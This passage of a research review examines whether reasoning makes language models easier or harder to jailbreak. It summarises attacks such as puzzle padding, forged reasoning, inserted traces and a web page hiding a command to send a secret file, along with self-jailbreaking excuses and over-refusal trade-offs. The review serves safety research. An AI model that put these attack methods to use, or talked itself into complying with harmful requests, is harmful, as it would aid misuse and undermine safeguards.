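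In the last stage, OpenAI uses reinforcement learning. The model answers more prompts without seeing the policy, and a reward model with access to the policy scores the answers. This teaches the model to use its reasoning trace more effectively. RLHF and Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training on feedback that a model gives according to written principles, use rules only to label or score answers, so the model being trained never learns the text of the rules.

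OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on jailbreaks from StrongREJECT and on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. It reports that o1 resisted jailbreaks better without refusing more harmless prompts, so a general tendency to refuse doesn't explain the result. But o1 differs from the other models in its safety training as well as its reasoning, and the comparison can't separate their effects.

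### What happened when o1 reasoned for longer

Zaremba and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of reasoning by varying the inference-time compute of o1-preview and o1-mini while keeping each model's weights fixed. They did not adversarially train the models for the tasks or give them any information about the attacks.

Many of their tests used maths problems. The prompt told the model to ignore any text between two markers, and the attacker controlled that text. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. In the many-shot version, the attacker filled the text between the markers with examples of the wrong behaviour. More examples made the attack stronger, but for any fixed number of examples, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer.

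When the attacker wanted the model to give seven times the correct answer, the attack's success rate rose with computation at first, then fell. Zaremba and colleagues think a model with very little time to reason couldn't work out the pattern well enough to follow it. Encoded requests are similar, because a model has to decode them before it can refuse or comply.

The same general result held in less artificial tests. In one, the model answered a factual question using a web page containing an attacker's instructions to output the word "COMPROMISED". More computation reduced the attack's success to zero in most settings. A version of o1 that accepts images also classified adversarial images more accurately when it reasoned for longer, though it improved on unaltered images too.

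In all these tasks, it is clear what counts as a correct answer. The maths prompts also included the rule, whereas a model facing a jailbreak has to recall the rule from training and decide whether it covers the request.

### Fixed jailbreaks and human attackers

For a more direct test, Zaremba and colleagues combined 35 known jailbreaks with 60 StrongREJECT requests that broke OpenAI's policies. They scored the models with a metric called goodness@0.1. For each request, it averages the goodness scores of the worst 10% of responses, and then averages the results over all requests:

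$$G_{0.1}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{|W_i|}\sum_{j\in W_i}g_{ij}$$

Here g_ij is the goodness of the response to request i under jailbreak j, and W_i is the set of jailbreaks that gave the worst tenth of responses to that request. Suppose an attacker tries 20 jailbreaks on one request, and 18 responses score 1, one scores 0.2 and one scores 0. The plain average is 0.91, but goodness@0.1 is 0.1, the average of the two worst scores. Goodness@0.1 measures how well a model resists an attacker who already knows which jailbreaks work best on each request, so a high score is much harder to reach than a high average over all jailbreaks. The models' scores rose almost steadily with computation.

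Zaremba and colleagues also had 40 people attack o1-preview at five levels of computation. The attackers didn't know which level they were facing, were given the levels in random order and rotated between batches. They tried to make the model break its policies on erotic content, illicit behaviour, extremism or self-harm, and human experts judged the results. The attacks continued until there were 20 successful prompts at each level. The researchers then tried each successful prompt at the other four levels, which gave 80 transferred prompts per level.

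| | Level 1 (lowest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Transferred prompts that succeeded | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

This is some of the best evidence for the view, because people were trying to get real policy violations from the same model and didn't know how long it was reasoning. If every attempt at a given level had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 9% at the lowest level and 4% at the highest. But levels 2 to 4 were about equally hard to attack, and there were only 20 successes per level. Under the same assumption, the gap of 11.6 attempts between the lowest and highest levels is barely larger than its margin of error of about 11.

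The transfer results have a different weakness. Levels 1 and 5 shared 60 of their 80 prompts, but the other 20 for each level came from attacks that had succeeded at the other level. If prompts that work at level 5, the most robust setting, are stronger, then level 1 had a harder test, which might explain part of the fall from 36% to 19%.

The protection also depends on the model doing the extra reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues found that attackers could get a model to think less than it normally would, which made it more vulnerable, especially with o1-mini. They point out that a developer could monitor for unusually short reasoning. Longer reasoning didn't always help. At all but the lowest compute setting, attacks succeeded more often when the model used an unusually large amount of computation than a typical amount.

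### When the attacker can reword the request

More computation gave little protection against an attacker that could reword misuse requests freely. Zaremba and colleagues used a smaller reasoning model as the attacker, in a loop similar to PAIR, with up to 25 attempts per request. The attacker consistently succeeded within a few attempts, however long the target reasoned. It once turned a question about hiding dangerous plans from a crisis helpline into a general request to compare online privacy tools.

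The researchers attribute this to a mismatch between the StrongREJECT grader and the model's policy. The grader compares the answer with the original request, so useful advice about privacy can count as a successful attack. But OpenAI's policy may allow that advice when the user shows no harmful intent. They found a similar problem when they reworded misuse requests in the past tense. Many-shot attacks then succeeded up to 25% of the time, compared with under 5% for the original wording. One apparent success was a general account of how people had plagiarised academic work. The researchers judged that this account contained nothing illegal.

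Other results from the same study partly support this explanation. The same grader scored the fixed jailbreaks, and more computation did help against those, which suggests that the grader becomes unreliable mainly when the attacker can remove the harmful intent. The human judges applied OpenAI's own policies, so the mismatch couldn't affect their verdicts, and the model was again harder to attack at the highest level of computation than at the lowest.

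However, the human attackers also found 20 real violations at the highest level, so a mismatch can't account for every failure. Zaremba and colleagues support their explanation with examples but don't report how many of the automated attacker's successes would violate OpenAI's policy. Without that number, we can't tell whether reasoning failed on the requests that matter most here or whether the test is weak evidence about reasoning.

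Later work at OpenAI suggests that the policy itself was part of the problem. Yuan and colleagues found that o3 refused a blunt request but answered a neutrally worded one for the same information, and the answer was just as useful to someone with bad intentions. OpenAI's earlier policy on illicit behaviour depended on whether the prompt appeared to seek advice for wrongdoing. For GPT-5, the company based the policy on whether the response would meaningfully help someone cause harm, and changed the safety training to match.

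The mismatch is therefore a good explanation of why longer reasoning didn't help, since a model can't enforce a rule that its policy lacks. But the answers can still be harmful, because an attacker who gets the information by asking politely has achieved the goal of the base request.

### Longer reasoning in open-weight models

Wu and colleagues tested whether the benefit extends beyond OpenAI's models by using budget forcing on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and Phi models. A longer reasoning budget raised QwQ-32B's resistance to prompt injection from about 35% to about 75%, while refusal of plain harmful requests stayed flat.

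This is partly because the injection prompts stated the rule to follow, while the harmful requests didn't. Those requests came from SORRY-Bench, which covers 45 categories from personal insults to malware, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether each response complied.

Wu and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning didn't help because harmful requests are often ambiguous. The models may also not have known a clear policy to apply, which is one of the conditions Zaremba and colleagues list. But a missing policy may not be the full explanation, because the tested models included the STAR-1 series, which other researchers had fine-tuned for safety, and Wu and colleagues report only minor fluctuations in refusals. Another possible explanation is the hypothesis in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) that extra computation helps most when models are already robust.

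All of these results concern final answers, and the trend reversed when Wu and colleagues scored the reasoning traces instead. Even for final answers, a model with thinking on can remain vulnerable to injection. VentureBeat reported from Anthropic's February 2026 system card that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface with extended thinking on and no added safeguards, an injection attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% within 200. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. These figures show how much the result can depend on the task, but they don't compare thinking on with thinking off.

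### Training a small model to reason about safety

If reasoning helps only when a model has learned to reason about safety, developers can try to train that skill. Kim and colleagues did this with a method called Training Adaptive Reasoners for Safety (TARS). They started with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model that doesn't write reasoning traces by default, and lightly fine-tuned it on about 3,600 traces and answers that DeepSeek-R1 wrote in response to harmful prompts. The traces were meant to give the model varied ways of reasoning that reinforcement learning could then improve, so they didn't all have to be safe.

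The second stage used 2,000 prompts, some harmful, some harmless, and some harmless but easy to mistake for harmful. The reward depended on the type of prompt:

$$r=r_f\times\begin{cases}r_s&\text{for a harmful prompt}\\ r_n&\text{for a harmless prompt}\end{cases}$$

Here r_f is 1 if the response has the right format and 0 if not, r_s is a safety score, and r_n is a helpfulness score. The mixture matters because a model can easily get a high r_s by refusing. When Kim and colleagues trained only on harmful prompts, the reward quickly reached its maximum, the responses became much shorter, and the model began to refuse harmless requests.

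Kim and colleagues compared TARS with several other methods, including reinforcement learning without reasoning traces and fine-tuning on more of DeepSeek-R1's traces without reinforcement learning. All used the same prompts and about the same training compute. They tested the models on 400 HarmBench requests under GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and persuasion attacks, and measured over-refusal on XSTest. TARS gave the best trade-off between safety and over-refusal. The model trained with TARS also did better than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with circuit breakers, both of which are more than five times as large.

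Reinforcement learning without reasoning gave a better overall trade-off than fine-tuning with reasoning. Writing a trace was therefore not enough by itself, and TARS did best because it combined reasoning with reinforcement learning. The results for the two reasoning models under GCG and PAIR, from versions trained on equal shares of harmful and harmless prompts, show how much the training method mattered:

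| | TARS | Fine-tuning with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GCG: responses that closed the trace | 68.7% | 91.9% |
| GCG: attacks resisted when the trace closed | 92.8% | 82.7% |
| GCG: attacks resisted when it didn't close | 83.8% | 78.9% |
| PAIR: responses that closed the trace | 99.9% | 94.8% |
| PAIR: attacks resisted when the trace closed | 94.5% | 73.0% |

Together, the GCG figures imply an attack success rate of about 10% for TARS and 18% for fine-tuning. The PAIR results are easier to interpret because GCG often broke the response format. Kim and colleagues think a white-box attack that did better against TARS would also do better against the other models.

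The comparison between TARS and reinforcement learning without reasoning is strong evidence that reasoning can help, since Kim and colleagues matched the prompts, the reward and the training compute. The benefit may not come entirely from reasoning at the time of the answer, because training on reasoning may also have changed how the model processes a request before it starts to reason. Even before the TARS model began its trace, its internal representations separated GCG attacks from harmless prompts more clearly than those of the other models.

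### Tests on newer models in 2026

Replications in 2026 have given the view less support. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) used deliberative alignment to train six small student models on traces from larger reasoning models, which served as teachers. The students learned to reason in the teachers' style but still gave some harmful answers, and using a safer teacher didn't always produce a safer student.

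When Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight responses per request, many requests that had first produced a harmful answer got a safe one more than half the time. The students had learned the safe behaviour but didn't apply it reliably, which helps an attacker who can try again. If a model answers a request safely 60% of the time, an attacker who samples three independent responses has a 78% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

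Pathmanathan and Huang traced the harmful answers to the student's original model. They compared the trained and original models' internal representations at the end of each response and found that they were more similar when the response was harmful. Choosing the least similar of eight responses reduced attack success by an average of 28% to 35% across three benchmarks, though scores on maths and general knowledge also fell. The weakness may be smaller in OpenAI's models, because the students had at most 14 billion parameters and OpenAI used a reasoning model to generate training data for itself.

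In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) examined whether reasoning models use their traces to decide whether to refuse. They tested Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and gpt-oss-20b. For each model, they trained a simple classifier to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal, using only the model's internal state at the first token of the trace. The classifiers were right 76% to 88% of the time, after adjusting for the different numbers of refusals and compliant answers.

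They also cut traces short and drew eight final answers from each. If q is the share of those answers that refuse, their measure of how undecided the model still is equals

$$4q(1-q)$$

This measure is 1 when half the answers refuse and 0 when they all refuse or all comply. After the first fifth of the trace, the average was already below 0.2 for every model. A model that refused 95% of the time would score about 0.2. Some traces switched between arguments for refusing and for complying, but 71% to 92% of those switches had no significant effect on the answer.

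Turning thinking on changed the majority outcome for at most 30% of prompts, and no model improved on both harmful and harmless prompts. Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning complied with more of both, while gpt-oss-20b refused more of both. Ri and colleagues used fixed prompts, so the results don't show how the models would respond to an attacker who adapts. An early decision could be correct, and training on traces may have helped the model reach it. But the results are hard to reconcile with the claim that models usually decide whether to refuse by checking a request against a policy.

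Reasoning doesn't necessarily make newer models better at detecting attacks, either. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) tested Gemini, Claude and GPT models as detectors of malicious prompts. All of them scored worse with thinking on, on a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms. The models were limited to a budget of 1,024 tokens or a low effort setting, so more reasoning might have produced a different result.

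A possible reply is that models need to spend more of their reasoning trace on safety. *RAPO* (2026) found that on one set of attacks, safety reasoning made up 27.9% of the trace when models refused and 15.7% when the jailbreak worked. The share fell as attacks became more complex. This doesn't show that safety reasoning causes refusals, because a model already likely to refuse may write more about safety.

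RAPO's training method rewards models for matching the amount of safety reasoning to the risk. When Ri and colleagues tested it, harmful compliance on Olmo-3-7B-Think fell from 70.6% to 17.7%, but refusals of harmless prompts rose from 21.2% to 49.9%. On gpt-oss-20b, both rates rose, harmful compliance from 26.5% to 44.0% and refusals of harmless prompts from 44.9% to 67.5%.

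## The view that reasoning makes models easier to jailbreak

People who think reasoning makes a model easier to jailbreak point out that reasoning can lead the model away from refusing as well as towards it. A harmful request placed within a long harmless task can become a small part of what the model is working on. The model can also invent an innocent purpose for the request, and an attacker can supply text that the model treats as its own reasoning.

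Researchers have found some evidence for each of these. However, a high success rate against a reasoning model alone doesn't support the view, because the same attack might work just as well on a model that doesn't reason. The practical risk also depends on whether ordinary users could carry out the attack and whether developers have changed their models since the tests.

### Long reasoning about a harmless task

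Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, began by testing whether the length of the reasoning trace affects how often s1-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, complies with harmful requests. Given 100 such requests from HarmBench, the model complied with 27% when the researchers cut its reasoning to a short placeholder, 51% when it reasoned normally, and 80% when the prompt encouraged it to reason longer than usual.

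The 27% and 51% were measured on the same weights, so they are fair evidence that reasoning made this model less safe. The 80% is harder to interpret, because prompting for long step-by-step work adds an instruction that the model would violate by refusing briefly. Competing objectives could explain that increase even in a model that doesn't write a trace. When Wu and colleagues lengthened traces without changing the prompt, refusals stayed roughly constant.

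The Fortune article *AI reasoning models that can ‘think’ are more vulnerable to jailbreak attacks* (Nolan, 2025) made this result look broader than it was. It gives the three figures in a discussion of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, without mentioning that they come from one open-weight model.

The main attack surrounds a harmful request with a long, difficult puzzle. The target model then spends most of its reasoning on harmless work, often for more than five minutes. A second language model writes the prompt and revises it, using the target's response and the length of its reasoning as feedback. On 100 HarmBench requests, the attack succeeded 99% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 94% on o4-mini, 100% on Grok 3 Mini and 94% on Claude 4 Sonnet. It also reached 100% on four other reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking. Three earlier attacks designed for reasoning models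 never passed 69% on the first four models. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the responses, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that automated judges can overestimate or underestimate refusals.

These very high rates don't show that long reasoning is the cause. Zhao and colleagues attacked only reasoning models, so the main test has no control. The attack also disguises the request and revises the disguise based on feedback. Both steps work on models that don't write a reasoning trace, as TAP did on GPT-4 Turbo. Running the same puzzles on an ordinary chat model, or with thinking mode off, would help separate the effect of the disguise from that of the reasoning.

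The closest thing to such a test used 50 requests on GPT-5-mini at three effort levels. The attack succeeded 72% of the time at minimal effort, 76% at low and 68% at high. Each rate has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the differences could easily be due to chance. The result supports the researchers' conclusion that raising the effort level doesn't reliably protect a model, but not the stronger claim that more reasoning makes the attack work better. However, the effort setting may not directly control the length of the trace.

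The attack requires no special access, since any user can send a model a puzzle. Zhao and colleagues told OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI about it before publishing. All four acknowledged the report, and several were evaluating ways to reduce the risk.

Newer models resist some other attacks well. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that persuasion succeeded on 3.00% of attempts with Claude Opus 4.8, 0.42% with Claude Fable 5 and 7.63% with Claude Fable 5.1. But a low success rate for one attack doesn't reliably predict a low rate for another. On Claude 4 Sonnet, the three earlier attacks succeeded 5% to 22% of the time, while the puzzle attack reached 94%.

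### What happens inside the model

Zhao and colleagues call their explanation refusal dilution. They looked for it in the activations of Qwen3-14B, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. They compared the average activations for harmful and harmless requests and used the difference to define a "refusal direction". The refusal signal measures how far an activation points that way:

$$R=\langle h_{\text{last}},\,v_{\text{refusal}}\rangle$$

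Here h_last is the activation at the last token of the input, and v_refusal is the refusal direction, with length 1. In an invented two-dimensional example, a direction of (0.6, 0.8) and an activation of (2, 1) give R = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.

The direction affects the model's behaviour. When the researchers removed it from the activations, the success rate of harmful requests rose from 11% to 91%. When they added it, compliance with harmless requests fell from 94% to 1%.

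They then put the same puzzle before harmful and harmless requests and cut the model's trace to six lengths, from about 1,000 to 47,000 tokens. As the trace grew, the refusal signal weakened for harmful requests but hardly changed for harmless ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b showed a similar pattern over a shorter range of lengths.

Zhao and colleagues also measured attention, which determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. They compared the attention on the harmful request, H, with the attention on the puzzle, P:

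$$\text{ratio}=\frac{\sum_{t\in H}\alpha_t}{\sum_{t\in P}\alpha_t}$$

Here α_t is the attention on token t. Both H and P are in the prompt, so a longer trace doesn't automatically lower this ratio. The ratio fell from 0.190 with a 1,000-token trace to 0.158 with a 4,000-token trace. The decline was clearest in some attention heads, the components that set these weights. Removing some of these heads weakened the refusal signal more than removing the same number of random heads.

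This is better evidence for dilution than the attack's success rates, because the prompt stayed the same while the trace changed. But these experiments measured the refusal signal, not how often the model's answer changed at each length. A fall of about a sixth in the attention ratio may not be enough to turn a refusal into a harmful answer.

Dilution may also come from long text in general. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) cites earlier findings that a long harmless context can weaken safety behaviour on its own. In its own tests, a system prompt about safety helped in short contexts but did worse than no such prompt in long ones. If a long document has the same effect as a long reasoning trace, models that don't reason share the weakness, although a reasoning model can produce the long text itself.

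The refusal signal fades more in some reasoning models than in others. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found that in models with poor safety scores, the signal dropped sharply in the last few tokens of reasoning before the answer. In models with better scores, including Qwen3's thinking models, it dropped little or not at all, and sometimes rose. Cutting the reasoning short made the less safe models refuse more often.

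A trace can also strengthen a refusal. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) altered the activations of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B to push it from refusing towards complying. This reversed 39% of refusals when they kept the original trace, 70% when they removed it, and 94% when the model wrote a new trace with its activations altered. About half of that last effect remained when the researchers kept the new trace but stopped altering the activations. In this model, the trace reinforced whichever decision it contained, so an attacker who can change the trace gains more than one who changes only the activations.

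### When a model argues itself into complying

A reasoning model can also reach a harmful answer with no attacker involved. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, describe models that talk themselves out of refusing a plainly harmful request by inventing the kind of excuses a persuasion attack would supply. In one case, a user asked about stealing customers' card details from a shop, and the model assumed that the user was a security professional testing the shop's defences. With the rule about film endings, a model might recall that it mustn't reveal the culprit, then decide that the user has probably seen the film.

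Yong and Bach tested open-weight models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, which developers had trained to reason using harmless material such as maths and code. On StrongREJECT's 313 requests, the share of harmful answers rose from less than 5% for the original models to between 60% and 95% for the versions trained to reason. A judge model rated only the final answers, from 1 (completely safe) to 5. The researchers set the threshold for a harmful answer at 2, so the rates may include some mildly harmful answers.

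GPT-5 then checked the traces for excuses and found them in 20% to 60% of the cases with harmful answers. If a model gave harmful answers to 80% of requests and 40% of those cases contained an excuse, self-jailbreaking could explain harmful answers to at most 32% of all requests, and the other 48% would need a different explanation.

The models could still recognise harmful requests. They labelled 95% to 99% of the same requests as unsafe when Yong and Bach asked for a classification. The training data for one series of models, s1.1, contained none of the common phrases from the excuses, such as "maybe the user", so the models weren't copying examples from it. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) also reports that models recognise a request as harmful and then override that judgement.

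Each reasoning model can be compared with its original version, which didn't go through the same training, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Earlier studies found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals even in models that don't reason, and Yong and Bach's measurements suggest that this happened here too. At the last token of the prompt, before any reasoning, the activations of s1.1-7B pointed towards compliance, while those of the original model pointed away from it.

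To isolate the effect of the excuses, Yong and Bach stopped s1.1-7B after a self-jailbreaking sentence and had it rewrite the sentence until it no longer contained an excuse. They compared how the two versions changed the model's activations in 102 examples:

| Sentence | Change in compliance | Change in perceived harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Excuse | +3.1 | −2.9 |
| Replacement | −0.2 | +0.1 |

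The text before each pair of sentences was identical, so the excuses themselves caused the difference. However, this test measured activations, not final answers. Ri and colleagues found that they could usually predict from a model's internal state at the start of the trace whether it would refuse, so an excuse might justify a decision the model was already likely to make. But in a second test, Yong and Bach raised the model's perception of harm just after an excuse and it refused more often, so how harmful the request seems to the model at that point does affect the answer.

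However, a model that makes excuses for a harmful request in its reasoning does not always comply. After Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B with 50 examples of safety reasoning added to its training data, it refused over 95% of harmful requests. About 37% of its safe responses still had an excuse in the reasoning trace.

Self-jailbreaking requires no access or skill beyond asking a question. But Yong and Bach tested only open-weight models, many of which had been trained to reason without further safety training. The rates of 60% to 95% therefore don't show how often commercial models with more safety training would jailbreak themselves. Developers can add safety examples to the training of later versions, but people can still run the originals they have downloaded.

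### When an attacker imitates the model's reasoning

An attacker can try to influence the reasoning by adding text to the prompt that imitates it. Kuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *H-CoT*, tested this with 50 requests for criminal strategies, presented as material for teaching. They sent each request five or ten times and counted the share of attempts that produced the harmful content:

| Model | Request alone | With imitated reasoning |
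|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.8% | 94.6% |
| o1-pro | 1.2% | 97.6% |
| o3-mini | 8.4% | 98.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.2% | 96.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 91.6% | 100% |

The attack made a large difference only for OpenAI's models, because the other two usually answered without it. o1's answer rate without the attack is low partly because the researchers designed the requests to make it refuse, but that doesn't explain why the attack succeeded on almost every attempt.

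Kuo and colleagues didn't test a model without reasoning. Their results could mean that reasoning models treat text that looks like their own reasoning as if they had generated it. But any language model tends to continue a pattern in its prompt, which is why many-shot prompting works. An ordinary chat model might therefore also have complied.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) gives stronger evidence that the imitation itself matters. In its test, agents read a web page with a hidden command to send a secret file to an attacker. Most models obeyed the bare command at most 2% of the time. When the page also contained forged reasoning in favour of the command, they obeyed 56% to 70% of the time. The paper attributes this to models mistaking the forged text for their own reasoning. The test isolates the effect of the forged text, but it covers prompt injection rather than jailbreaking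 and doesn't compare reasoning models with models that don't reason.

Paying customers could carry out H-CoT without special access. Kuo and colleagues attacked o1 and o1-pro through the ChatGPT website with Pro accounts. They attacked o3-mini through an interface that hid its trace, using text based on o1's reasoning, and still succeeded 98% of the time. Hiding a model's trace therefore doesn't prevent the attack if another model's trace is available. They still recommend hiding safety reasoning, because attackers can learn from it. They noticed that OpenAI had begun hiding it for some dangerous requests to o3-mini.

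OpenAI's changes didn't always make its models safer. Between January and February 2025, o1 became less likely to refuse the requests in several categories. Its behaviour also varied with the apparent location of the user's internet connection, which suggests the results depended partly on how OpenAI ran the service.

Later tests found much lower success rates on some newer models. When Zhao and colleagues ran H-CoT on HarmBench requests, it succeeded 11% of the time on Claude 4 Sonnet, but 60% to 66% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and Grok 3 Mini. *Reasoning as an Attack Surface* (2026) reports success rates of 36% on GPT-5, 54% on o1-mini, 86% on o3-mini and 92% on DeepSeek-R1. In the chat tests from *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, forged reasoning succeeded more than 80% of the time on o4-mini and the gpt-oss models, and 17% to 52% of the time on models in the GPT-5 series.

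These studies used different requests and judges, so their rates aren't directly comparable. But in both studies that tested GPT-5 models, which also reason, those models resisted these attacks better than OpenAI's earlier reasoning models. This shows that reasoning models can become harder to attack in this way.

### Text inserted into the trace and model size

An attacker can also write directly into an open-weight model's reasoning trace. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) first tested this on maths, science and coding problems. When they asked DeepSeek's R1-Distill models whether a passage of reasoning was about the wrong problem, the larger ones were almost always right. But when the researchers inserted such passages into the models' traces, the models solved far fewer problems, in the worst case losing 92%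 of their original accuracy.

Larger models were worse at recovering from short irrelevant passages. The smallest R1-Distill model, with 7 billion parameters, scored 1.3 times as high as the largest, with 70 billion. The researchers read 30 of the largest model's failures, and in 28 it had continued the inserted line of thought. It often stopped to check its work, but it checked the irrelevant problem instead of returning to the user's question.

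Yang and colleagues then turned this into a jailbreak test. The user asked a harmless question, and the researchers inserted a harmful one and a short jailbreak prompt into the model's reasoning trace. They tested three model families (R1-Distill, s1.1 and EXAONE Deep) with 200 HarmBench requests and ten jailbreak prompts. The smallest model in each family gave harmful answers least often. These models were also the most likely to answer the user's harmless question, so they weren't safer just because they refused more.

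The researchers also put the harmful question and a nearly identical jailbreak prompt in the user's message. This reversed the trend for the R1-Distill models, with larger models resisting better. The models and jailbreak prompts were almost the same in both tests, so the location of the attack seems to matter. However, only the attack in the trace also had to draw the model away from a harmless question. A developer who tests only user messages could conclude that a larger model is safer and miss a weakness in how it handles its trace.

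This experiment had no control without reasoning, so it can't show whether having a trace makes a model easier to jailbreak overall. An attacker with the weights of an ordinary chat model can also prefill its answer. A fair comparison would have to include that attack and allow for the possibility that a reasoning model recovers from prefilled text in its trace but not in its answer, or the reverse.

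Most users of commercial models can't write into the reasoning trace, so Yang and colleagues couldn't test o1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But according to *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel* (2026), DeepSeek's interface for V4 Flash lets customers edit the model's reasoning, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview don't expose theirs.

An attacker may also get text into a model's reasoning indirectly, because some models search the web or run code while they reason, and the results can contain hostile text. In *I Think, Therefore I Attack*, Illendula, Livingston and colleagues (2026) tested inserted reasoning in agents built on open-weight models and found that its effect varied widely between models.

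## The view that safety training and deployment explain the gap

OpenAI's o1-preview became harder to attack when it reasoned for longer, while the open-weight s1-32B complied with more harmful requests when it reasoned than when it didn't. OpenAI had trained o1 to reason about its safety policy, whereas s1-32B had learned to reason mainly from maths and science problems. Some people therefore think a model's resistance to jailbreaks depends mostly on how well its developer trained it to refuse and how good the filters around it are, rather than on whether it reasons.

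### Reasoning models with different training

If this view is right, two reasoning models with different safety training should differ a lot. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, found such a difference between DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. They sent harmful requests to five models, mostly without any jailbreak, and GPT-4o judged most of the responses. One test had 5,694 prompts based on government regulations and company policies. The others covered cybersecurity, with 377 requests for help with cyberattacks, 500 tests of running unsafe code, and 200 conversations in which the model had instructions to trick a victim, played by another model, into a phishing scam. The table shows how often each model behaved safely:

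| Model | Reasoning trace | Regulations and policies | Cyberattacks | Unsafe code | Phishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 52.9% | 27.1% | 70.4% | 4.0% |
| R1-70b | Yes | 46.0% | 22.3% | 43.2% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 38.8% | 14.6% | 82.2% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 51.6% | 7.4% | 49.6% | 0% |
| o3-mini | Yes | 70.1% | 80.9% | 95.4% | 95.0% |

o3-mini was far safer than R1 on every test, although both models reason. It paid only a small price in over-refusal, since it fully answered 92.8% of XSTest's harmless prompts, compared with 96.0% for R1. Zhou and colleagues also found a large gap between o3-mini and the R1 models under jailbreaks and prompt injection. However, o3-mini is available only through a commercial service, so filters may account for some of the difference.

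DeepSeek made R1-70b by distillation, fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on R1's outputs. The resulting model was less safe than Llama on all four tests. The 5-point drop on cyberattacks could be due to chance, but the 27-point drop on unsafe code is far too large to be. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning weakened Llama's existing safety training, as earlier researchers had found with other kinds of fine-tuning. The comparison can't rule out that the reasoning traces themselves made the model less safe. To check, researchers could fine-tune Llama on R1's final answers alone and see whether it became just as unsafe.

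R1 and DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning, are harder to rank. R1 was 13 points safer on regulations and policies but 33 points less safe on unsafe code. If reasoning simply made models safer or less safe, R1 should have changed in the same direction on both. DeepSeek's safety training may have covered ordinary questions better than technical tasks, although reasoning could also affect the two differently.

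Zhou and colleagues noticed that R1's reasoning traces usually determined whether it refused. The model refused if it considered safety in its trace and concluded that the request was unsafe. It complied if it never considered safety or concluded that the request was acceptable. This fits the view that safety training and deployment explain the gap, if training determines whether the model considers safety in its trace.

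Further training can also make a model safer without removing its reasoning. After Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B with a few safety examples, it refused almost all plain harmful requests while still writing traces, so the traces alone can't have made it unsafe. But the new examples taught the model to reason about safety, so people who think reasoning protects models can cite the same result. A model that refuses plain requests may also still comply with a jailbreak.

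Newer open-weight models also vary widely in how often they comply with dangerous requests. *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, describes a test of 15 of them by Arena, a company that ranks AI models. Arena took 735 dangerous requests from real conversations and ran each five times per model, with the models working as agents in a sandbox without internet access. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, complied in 3.6% of runs, while MiniMax's M3.1 Flash complied in 44.2%.

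Arena also found that models complied 26.9% of the time when their first step was to use a tool, but only 2.1% when they wrote some text first. A model that is already going to refuse will usually start by writing a refusal, so the lower rate may reflect decisions already made rather than a benefit of thinking before acting.

### Why extra reasoning might help only some models

The Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH) is one way to combine the bystander view with the other two. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* proposes that the more closely a model's training data resembles the parts of the attacked input, the more robustness extra computation adds. A model that is already fairly robust should therefore gain the most from reasoning.

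The argument is that a reasoning defence needs a rule to reason about, such as an instruction to ignore the attacker's text, and that the model must still be able to follow instructions when it reads the attacked input. If the attack makes the input too unlike the training data, the model may misread it, and then more reasoning won't help. A model that has seen parts of the attack in training may be able to combine what it learned about them and apply the rule to the whole attack.

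A simplified formula shows what follows. Let u be the chance that a model understands the attacked input well enough to apply its rules, and v the chance that it then applies them correctly:

$$P(\text{resist}) = u \times v$$

Suppose longer reasoning raises v from 0.5 to 0.9. A model with u = 0.9 would then resist 81% of attacks instead of 45%, while a model with u = 0.1 would resist only 9% instead of 5%.

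The hypothesis came from a result that Zaremba and colleagues hadn't explained. When they attacked a version of o1 with altered images, raising computation to the highest level lowered the success rate only from 46% to 39%, whereas the success rates of many text attacks fell towards zero.

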